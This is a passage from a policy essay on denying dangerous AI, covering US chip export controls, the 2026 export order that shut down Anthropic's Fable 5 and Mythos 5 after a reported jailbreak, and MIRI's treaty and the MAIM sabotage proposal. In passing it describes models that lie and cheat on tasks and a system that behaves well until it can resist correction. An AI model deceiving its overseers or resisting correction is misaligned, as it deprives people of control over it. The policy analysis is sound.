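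The largest difference is that aviation's disasters were limited enough in scale for the industry to learn from them. Its deadliest accident, a collision between two airliners at Tenerife in 1977, killed 583 people. Airlines and regulators learned from it, as they did from hundreds of smaller crashes. Many AI failures are also limited in scale, including bad medical advice, faulty software and most fraud. Aviation's methods of reporting and investigation should work fairly well for them.

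Safety rules like those in aviation would not help with a first failure so severe that nobody could recover from it, such as a permanent loss of control over a very powerful system. Supporters of the aviation model can reply that smaller failures would probably come first and give regulators time to act. That may be true if the small failures have the same causes as the large one, but a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to resist correction would give little warning. Regulators can also be slow to act on a very clear warning, as they were when the 737 MAX kept flying for more than four months after a fatal crash.

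If regulators take the risk of an unrecoverable failure seriously, they need a convincing safety case before anyone builds or runs the system. Aviation already puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, because no airliner may carry paying passengers without a certificate. But an uncertified aircraft can still make test flights with a small crew over empty country, where a crash kills few people. For some AI systems, the test itself might be the dangerous step. Applying aviation's rule to them would mean forbidding their development until researchers found a safe way to test them, which in practice is universal denial.

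## American export controls on AI chips and models

The United States already practises selective denial of AI. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and the machines that make them to China and some other countries. In June 2026 it used the same body of law against two finished AI models, and their developer shut both down worldwide for more than two weeks.

### CoCom, the Cold War forerunner

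From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). Its members, eventually most of NATO plus Japan and Australia, agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear items and dual-use industrial goods. Any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item. CoCom had no founding treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

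One careless member could undermine the effort. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union milling machines, with Norwegian control systems, that could make quieter submarine propellers. The export papers described a simpler model, and Western officials found out only after the machines had arrived.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston 2025) finds that such bodies are too slow and inflexible for the controls the United States wanted to place on China. The United States therefore acted alone in 2022, then sought agreement with the Netherlands and Japan, which make essential chipmaking equipment. One American official conceded at the time that the controls would lose effect if other countries did not join.

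### How the chip controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export control office of the US Commerce Department, issued the original rule on 7 October 2022. By BIS's own account, it covered advanced chips, their use in supercomputers, and chipmaking equipment. Allen and Goldston describe four kinds of control that the United States has combined since then:

- Controls on listed items, such as chips above a certain performance.
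- Controls on named buyers, such as Huawei, China's leading AI chip company.
- Controls on uses, which can restrict an ordinary product if it will help a factory make advanced chips.
- Controls on services, which stop Americans from helping such a factory even if they sell it nothing.

Another rule extends American law to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. In December 2024, BIS applied it to certain foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one chip made with American tools. Allen and Goldston note that practically every chip in the world is made with such tools.

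BIS decides which chips to control mainly by a measure called total processing performance (TPP):

*TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits*

Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total processing performance (TPP) is roughly 990 × 16, or 15,800. Since October 2023, a data-centre chip has needed a licence for China if its TPP is 4,800 or more. Chips with a lower TPP can also need one if their performance per unit of chip area is high enough. Without that second test, a buyer could link several small chips to do the work of a large one.

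The 2023 rule replaced a 2022 rule under which BIS controlled only chips that combined high performance with very fast connections to other chips. Nvidia had responded to the 2022 rule by slowing the connections, keeping the processing power the same and selling the modified chips to China as the A800 and H800. BIS concluded that these chips could train AI models nearly as well as the originals. After the 2023 rule, Nvidia designed another chip for China, the H20, with much less processing power but fast memory, which is useful for running trained models.

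### Tightening and loosening

The Biden administration kept tightening the controls until it left office. In December 2024 it restricted exports of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on and added 140 companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to named buyers. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which created a worldwide licensing system for chips and placed some model weights under export control for the first time.

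The Trump administration has both tightened and loosened controls. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. It blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on named companies to firms they own, but it suspended this change after a trade truce with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

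The largest loosening came in January 2026, in BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Officials would consider applications to sell certain chips to China case by case instead of presuming refusal. BIS set the ceiling at a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second. These limits made Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 and faster memory, eligible for case-by-case review but excluded the newer Blackwell chips.

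Few of these chips reached China at first. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), but the records mark them "Approved, not shipped". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that BIS head Jeffrey Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that only a very small quantity had arrived, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (2026).

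By then China was also restricting imports. In August it let ByteDance and Tencent import their first H200s under case-by-case licences, but required most of each company's allowance to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026) in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*. In November Nvidia's interim chief executive said the company had stopped these shipments after sales of $2.4 billion (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

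### Smuggled and rented chips

Smugglers usually buy chips through a company that looks like an acceptable customer, then send them on to China through a third country. In December 2025, US Justice Department prosecutors described a network that had tried to export at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. Its buyers claimed the chips were for customers in the United States or places such as Taiwan and Thailand. Workers in American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an apparently fictitious brand.

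The industry research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have been smuggled, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Any such figure is uncertain because smuggling is hidden, but it suggests a large, organised trade. Lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled an investigation into the diversion of Nvidia chips in Singapore, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports.

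Chinese companies could also, more simply, rent the chips. The controls had mostly restricted where chips could go, so a company in Beijing could send its work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia. In October 2026 the Russian technology site ServerNews, citing the *South China Morning Post*, put China's rented foreign computing power at the equivalent of 1 million H100s that year, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

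In November, BIS issued a rule to restrict the renting of advanced chips, which it said would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around limits on physical shipments (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million, or about 760 H100s. Linked data centres are counted together, so an operator cannot avoid the rule by splitting a customer's work between buildings.

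The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion in AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule appeared, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It is too early to say how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

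### What the controls have achieved

The clearest effect is on the amount of computing power inside China. The research group Epoch AI studied one of the country's largest data centres, a Huawei site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*). The researchers counted cooling units in satellite images and estimated how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales figures to work out which chips probably filled them.

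Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028.

A country can make up for small sites by building many of them, but Huawei doesn't make enough chips for that. In a study of the company's plans to 2030, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so its output will have the computing power of about 880,000 H100s, less than 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. These figures compare theoretical performance. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap wider,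 although the company is good at connecting many weak chips into one system.

The controls almost certainly caused much of this gap. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 contained processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from South Korea, some of it stockpiled or smuggled. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output might stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Chinese factories also lack the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI doubts that China will make its own before 2030.

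The effect on Chinese AI models is much smaller. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the best American models by only months. Sebastian Raschka reports in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, led open-weight models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index in early December 2026. But American companies have stronger unreleased models, so comparing public models understates the gap.

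A company with limited computing power can stay close to the leading developers in several ways. It can use chips acquired before controls covered them. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly trained a 2024 model on Nvidia chips it had stockpiled before the first controls, and trained its R1 model on H800s, which were legal to export to China until October 2023. A company can also use distillation, in which it asks a stronger model many questions and trains a new model on the answers. And it can find more efficient methods, which a shortage of chips encourages.

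DeepSeek now uses Chinese chips as well. In December 2026 it said that Huawei's Ascend 950 already handled substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode. Weaker chips can serve users more easily than they can train a leading model, but Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* finds that Chinese chips are beginning to power training too. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines.

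### Delay against substitutes

Supporters of the controls want to keep China short of chips while the technology is advancing fastest. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. If all 879,000 chips approved in early 2026 had been H200s, they would have roughly matched Huawei's entire output for the year.

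Opponents answer that a country cut off from foreign chips will build its own chip industry, and the controls will then stop working. There is some evidence for this. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeds what it can make. American controls gave Huawei those customers and the revenue to develop better chips. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue in *Lawfare* that export controls cannot stop the spread of advanced AI.

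The events of 2026 weaken the idea that selling China more chips would remove its incentive to rely less on foreign ones. When the United States offered H200s, China limited its companies' purchases. China had been trying to reduce its dependence on foreign chips since well before 2022, and the controls seem to have made that policy more urgent. Chinese officials have seen the supply cut off once and would be unwise to assume that it will stay open.

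Controls on chipmaking equipment are the stronger part of the policy because they restrict China's ability to make substitutes, whereas controls on finished chips increase demand for substitutes without restricting their production. Relying on equipment controls also makes the policy depend heavily on the Netherlands and Japan, as CoCom depended on its members.

So far the United States has probably gained a lead of several years in the quantity and quality of chips, but a much smaller one in the quality of models. Having fewer chips still limits how many experiments China can run, how many users it can serve and how many AI agents it can run at once, and these limits may matter more as AI does a growing share of AI research. The loopholes weaken the chip advantage. If the estimate of rented computing power is right, Chinese companies could use more computing power abroad in 2026 than Huawei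 produced that year. It would be a mistake to judge chip denial a failure before it has been tried with the rental market closed.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Developers can also practise denial by restricting who may use a model. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own systems. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them.

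This gave defenders a head start that would last only until other developers caught up. Anthropic also wanted to sell the model's other abilities. On 9 June it released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was available to everyone and had filters that blocked dangerous requests about hacking, along with many harmless ones. Anthropic said at the launch that no filter was likely to be perfect.

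### The order of 12 June

Within days, researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. The jailbreak led Fable 5 to identify some software flaws that it was supposed to leave alone. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and about 24 hours of hurried discussions followed, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

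At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to have a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Commerce Department gave the company 90 minutes to comply, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

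The public learned the government's reasons from leaks. On Saturday an American official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). On Monday 15 June Reuters reported that the letter cited possible misuse by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia (Kim, *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse*, 2026). Bloomberg published the letter on Tuesday.

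On 23 June one customer, the American legal technology company Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, which it said threatened its existence (The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026)).

On 26 June Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department extends export controls to advanced AI models* (2026)). On 30 June another letter withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Fable 5 became available again the next day, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved organisations.

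Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the jailbreak. In its tests, several less capable models found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also shown how an attacker could exploit one of them, and every model tested could do the same, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time but also refuses more harmless programming requests. Anthropic has an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government has published no evidence that contradicts its account. Researchers at the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong.

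### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department issued the order through an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for a certain transaction. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that chip companies receive such letters fairly regularly about particular customers in China, but that the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

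American law treats some disclosures inside the country as exports. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Chinese colleague in the same office, the law regards it as an export to China. Lawyers call this a deemed export. It occurs only when someone "releases" technology or source code to a foreign person, broadly someone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident.

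Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using Fable 5 counts as an export. A user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code. BIS has said that potential access alone does not release a technology, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Giving an engineer the weights, however, would probably count as a release.

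The government could reply that distillation lets users extract much of a model's ability through its answers. The essay counters that an expert can sometimes reconstruct something like a program's source code from the finished version, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another argument, that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make a controlled item. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and named no such items. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

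A narrower problem was that the letter cited a regulation on military intelligence users from a specified group of countries but applied to every foreigner, including people who are hard to fit into that category, such as a nurse in Canada.

No court has settled these questions. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The November chip rule doesn't settle them either. It requires a licence to export the chips in a data centre, which are plainly goods, so it does not depend on treating a customer's use of them as an export. It also formally removed model weights from the list of controlled items. The Commerce Department could still send another company a letter like the one Anthropic received, and a court would have to consider the question from the beginning.

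### For and against emergency denial

The best argument for the order is that it could be carried out quickly and reversed easily. Anthropic could switch both models off within hours, and back on if the alarm proved false, while a successful attack on a power grid or a bank might be much harder to reverse. Waiting can also do harm, as the second Boeing 737 MAX crash showed. An official who had just heard that the safeguards on a powerful hacking model had failed could reasonably prefer to stop it first and investigate afterwards.

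The order also led Anthropic, in 18 days, to build a stronger filter and promise the government earlier access to future models. But Anthropic was already working with federal testers and might well have done both if asked.

On the public evidence, the order was a mistake. If other available models could do the same things, including one whose weights anyone could download, then removing Fable 5 denied an attacker very little. Even a sound emergency power needs someone to check for such alternatives before or soon after it is used. According to S&P Global, Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to.

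Secrecy made the decision harder to trust. The government acted on a report from one technology company about another, and it is unclear whether any independent expert had confirmed the finding. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models, so some observers suspected retaliation. Rasser argues that the process was inadequate whatever the motive, and proposes a permanent agency to review such cases. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe releases, provided the law sets out a fair and transparent procedure.

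The shutdown also took a tool away from the people who protect computer systems, who have to find flaws to repair them just as attackers do to exploit them. Signatories of an open letter quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* complained that the order had taken the best models away from defenders. The problem has not fully gone away, because CyberScoop expects the new filter to make Fable 5 even harder to use for defence.

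The episode raised doubts among allies about relying on American AI. Under CoCom, allied governments had a vote on what to withhold from an adversary, but in June 2026 the United States treated their citizens the same as Russia's, without warning. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, describes European anger and gains for Chinese competitors, and IAPP reports calls for greater technological independence. A European bank that wants a model the US government can't switch off can download an open-weight model, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

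## Proposals to keep dangerous AI from being built or spread

American export controls keep AI chips from some countries, but they don't stop American companies from building more powerful systems and losing control of them. Two proposals try to address that danger too. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. It would ban everyone, including the countries in charge of it, from building superintelligence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) would let the major powers keep advanced AI but deny it to terrorists and rogue states. It would rely on the threat of sabotage to deter any major power from trying to dominate the others.

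### MIRI's case for a halt

Scher and colleagues note that training sets billions of model weights automatically, and that nobody can read an AI's goals from those weights or set the goals by hand. Today's models sometimes lie to users and cheat on tasks despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would plausibly kill everyone, either deliberately or as a side effect of pursuing something else. They don't claim to prove this, but they say that many experts put the chance of extinction at around 10 percent, and that governments refuse far smaller risks from nuclear power.

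They want a worldwide halt because a partial one would not last. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up within a couple of years.

### Limits on training, chips and research

The draft measures training by the total number of calculations it takes.

| Calculations in the training run | Rule | Time needed on 16 Nvidia H100 chips |
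| --- | --- | --- |
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> | No permission needed | Up to a week |
| 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and developers may use only listed methods | A week to two years |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Banned | More than two years |

Scher and colleagues set the ceiling low because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train its V3 model, so the agreement would forbid training at a scale companies have already reached. People could keep using existing models, but could not train them further with more than 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which set a ceiling on training. MIRI's is the lowest, and two of the others would allow a thousand times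 as many calculations.

Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, anyone with more computing power than sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it at a declared and monitored site. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to these sites.

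At each site, inspectors would check that the chips were running permitted models and not training forbidden ones. They could measure power use, install cameras, or rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips. Chips exchange far more data during training than when they run a finished model, so slow cables would allow ordinary use but make large training runs impractical. If the inspectors still could not tell what a site was doing, its owner would have to switch the chips off.

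These limits would fail if researchers kept finding ways to train models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of calculations needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once took 10<sup>24</sup> calculations would take about 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> after four years. Someone with 16 H100s could then train it in nine days.

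The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on more efficient AI chips. A technical body would ban some of this work and supervise the rest. Research on particular uses, such as diagnosing disease, could continue. To enforce the limits, governments would interview researchers, track where they work, place auditors in some organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers.

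### Enforcement and the end of the halt

The United States and China would run the agreement through an executive council. Other countries might join the council later, and each member would have a veto. Members would refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If a country or company seemed to be building superintelligence, members would normally try sanctions and other ordinary pressure first. As a last resort, any member could sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the others would promise not to retaliate.

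A country could leave the agreement on a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. It would still face attack if it then tried to build superintelligence. These terms would make leaving very hard for most countries, but it is unclear who could enforce them against the United States or China.

The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the halt once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in controlling AI, experts agree that the researchers' methods would work on a superintelligence, and governments can prevent misuse. They think meeting these conditions could take decades, after which development should resume in a cautious project under global monitoring.

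### What the draft borrows

Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for nearly every article. The main ones are these:

| Earlier treaty | Precedent for the draft |
| --- | --- |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Limits set below what members already have, which forced navies to scrap ships |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Peaceful use in return for inspection |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | A promise not to interfere with satellites and other means of watching from outside |
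| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, 1987 | Long-term monitoring of factories |
| START I, 1991 | Declared locations, on-site inspections and shared data from missile tests |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Short-notice inspection of suspicious sites, and a procedure for disputes |

The limits on research draw mainly on American law, including a 1946 act that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it. Scher and colleagues accept that precedents show only that governments have agreed to similar measures, not that such measures would work for AI.

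The draft also weakens challenge inspections, one of the most important provisions it borrows from the chemical treaty. Under the treaty, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. The draft instead requires the council to agree unanimously to start one, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each would then have to rely on its intelligence services to find whatever the other refused to show.

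### Keeping AI from rogue actors

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, propose that the major powers control chips, model weights and finished models to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states. These countries could cooperate on this even as rivals, just as the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse.

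Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that identified each chip and its recipient, and inspectors would visit recipients to check that they still had the chips. A chip can also estimate its own location by measuring how long signals take to travel between it and several known places. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to tell which country the chip is in. The chip could then shut down if it wasn't allowed there. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect such features to be perfectly secure, so they would use them alongside inspections.

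Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI companies protect their model weights well enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but not the best foreign intelligence services. They think stopping those services too would take years and drive away foreign researchers, many of them Chinese, on whom American companies depend. They worry more about public release, which nobody can undo, and want countries to agree not to release the weights of any model with the skills of an expert virologist.

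Developers would filter the inputs and outputs of models that the public can use, check customers' identities, and train the models to refuse dangerous requests. A verified virologist could then get help that an anonymous user could not. Governments would test these safeguards, and developers would be partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer liability to licensing because good practice changes too quickly for most agencies to keep up.

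### Sabotage between major powers

Hendrycks and colleagues call their plan for the major powers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one country tries to build superintelligence, it may lose control and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate its rivals. The rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, and the country, knowing this, should hold back.

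The rivals would begin with espionage, then secretly corrupt the project's data or damage its training runs. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, and after that they might bomb it or threaten other targets. Hendrycks and colleagues think such a project would be very hard to protect. Building a data centre deep underground could take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and the centre would still be vulnerable to hackers and insiders.

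They argue that this standoff already exists and needs no long treaty negotiation, although governments should make it safer. In their view, rivals should make clear which acts would provoke which responses, build large data centres away from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a site that only serves ordinary customers. The standoff is meant to be temporary. As AI made countries richer and relations improved, the rivals might eventually develop superintelligence together, slowly and under shared supervision.

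Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the dangerous capabilities and a treaty without verification or force behind it would collapse. MIRI's draft, published eight months later, provides for both verification and force. The two proposals are more similar than their labels suggest, because both ultimately depend on governments being willing to attack a data centre.

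### What would have to be true

Both proposals depend on four conditions, though in different ways.

| Condition | MIRI's halt | Superintelligence Strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic danger | AI could escape control and kill everyone | Small groups could use AI for mass killing, and one country's project could threaten all the others |
| Lasting compute chokepoint | Dangerous training needs many specialised chips throughout the halt | Rogue actors cannot get enough chips, and major projects need large, vulnerable data centres |
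| Detectable violations | Members can find secret clusters and secret research | Major powers can see each other's projects in time and track chips elsewhere |
| Willing great powers | The United States and China accept limits and inspections | Each would attack a dangerous project, and both help keep AI from rogue actors |

The evidence of danger is stronger for misuse than for loss of control. OpenAI's o3 outscored expert virologists on a written test, and later models could find and exploit software flaws. The case that AI could cause human extinction still rests mainly on argument and expert opinion. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI surpassed humans at all tasks. Most respondents therefore put the chance lower, although a much smaller chance could still justify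 a halt. Some influential voices in China share the concern. The blogger jacquesthibs (2026) writes in *Trump on superintelligence* that in November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi* warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The journal did not call for a slowdown.

The draft mainly restricts training because the models of mid-2025 seemed safe enough to run, an assumption that is weaker today. Scher and colleagues warned that if a model could do catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research, inspectors would also have to control its use, which is harder. AI now does a growing share of AI research, so a halt agreed today would probably need at least some of those more intrusive controls on use from the start.

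### Chips as a lasting chokepoint

Access to chips still limits who can train the most powerful models, and China remains short of chips. But MIRI's ceiling weakens as training becomes more efficient. At the estimated threefold gain each year, the calculations needed for a given level of ability would have fallen by a factor of about 3.3 in the 13 months since November 2025. A training run at the ceiling could now produce a model about as capable as DeepSeek-V3, whose own training exceeded the ceiling. The real rate may be faster now that AI helps with the research.

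The draft partly allows for this by letting the head of its technical body lower the ceiling immediately for 30 days, or longer if the council agrees. But a sudden discovery would be harder to handle than a steady trend. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought a sevenfold saving by itself, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Better methods weaken the controls on rogue actors sooner, because a terrorist group doesn't have to train a leading model if it can download one that is nearly as good. Kimi K2.7, whose weights are public, matched Fable 5 at exploiting one software flaw. If o3's score on the virology test marks expert skill, some open-weight models have probably reached that level too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation mainly provides time to strengthen hospitals, power grids and other defences, and the evidence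 from 2026 doesn't support a stronger claim.

### Secret projects

Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. By their figures, 100 H100s could reach the banned level of training in about four months, and the chips would cost roughly $3 million. A country could therefore break the rule with a cluster that inspectors might never find. This would not matter much at first, because the ban starts well below the level they consider dangerous, but each improvement in training methods would reduce that margin.

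The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia shows that outsiders can find and roughly measure a very large site. But the top of its estimated range was about four times the bottom, and satellite images could not show what the chips were doing. Scher and colleagues thought smugglers had already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. SemiAnalysis's later estimate of 1.5 gigawatts of smuggled chips probably implies a total near or above the top of that range.

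Secret research would be even harder to detect. Scher and colleagues rely on the small number of people with the necessary skills, perhaps 5,000 at the leading companies, to make detection possible. A large secret project would involve many people who might talk to an inspector or a foreign government. But as AI agents take over more of the work, such a project would need fewer people. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check MIRI's limits but leaves open which research to restrict. Inspectors would need a fairly clear answer to know what to look for.

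Members would also need time to respond once they found a secret project. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months ahead. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause, so after two years the same work would take only 5.7 months. As the warning time shrinks, the countries need more monitoring, until monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. In this example, that happens after 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much.

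Gan chose those numbers to illustrate the argument, not as a forecast. The mechanism is still a serious problem for a halt that might last decades. Under MIRI's draft, the council may limit the production of new AI chips but doesn't have to. If Gan is right, that limit should probably be mandatory.

### How willing the great powers are

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said they had agreed to "joint guardrails", although jacquesthibs notes that China's record of the meeting adds little detail. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also reached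 an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI.

These steps resemble the first stage of MIRI's suggested path, a joint declaration by the two leaders and limits on certain uses. They are far from letting Chinese inspectors approve a training run in Texas. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) describes a basic difference over international rules. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reports that the two countries still disagree about AI chips and export controls. Scher and colleagues said in 2025 that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and it still doesn't.

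Mutual sabotage requires less trust, but there is little public evidence that it is restraining anyone. American companies openly say they want to build superintelligence. In 2026, the United States approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to China, which seems inconsistent with believing that Chinese AI might soon threaten its survival. Supporters of MAIM could reply that sabotage may be secret, or that no project is yet close enough to provoke an attack.

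### Lost benefits and concentrated power

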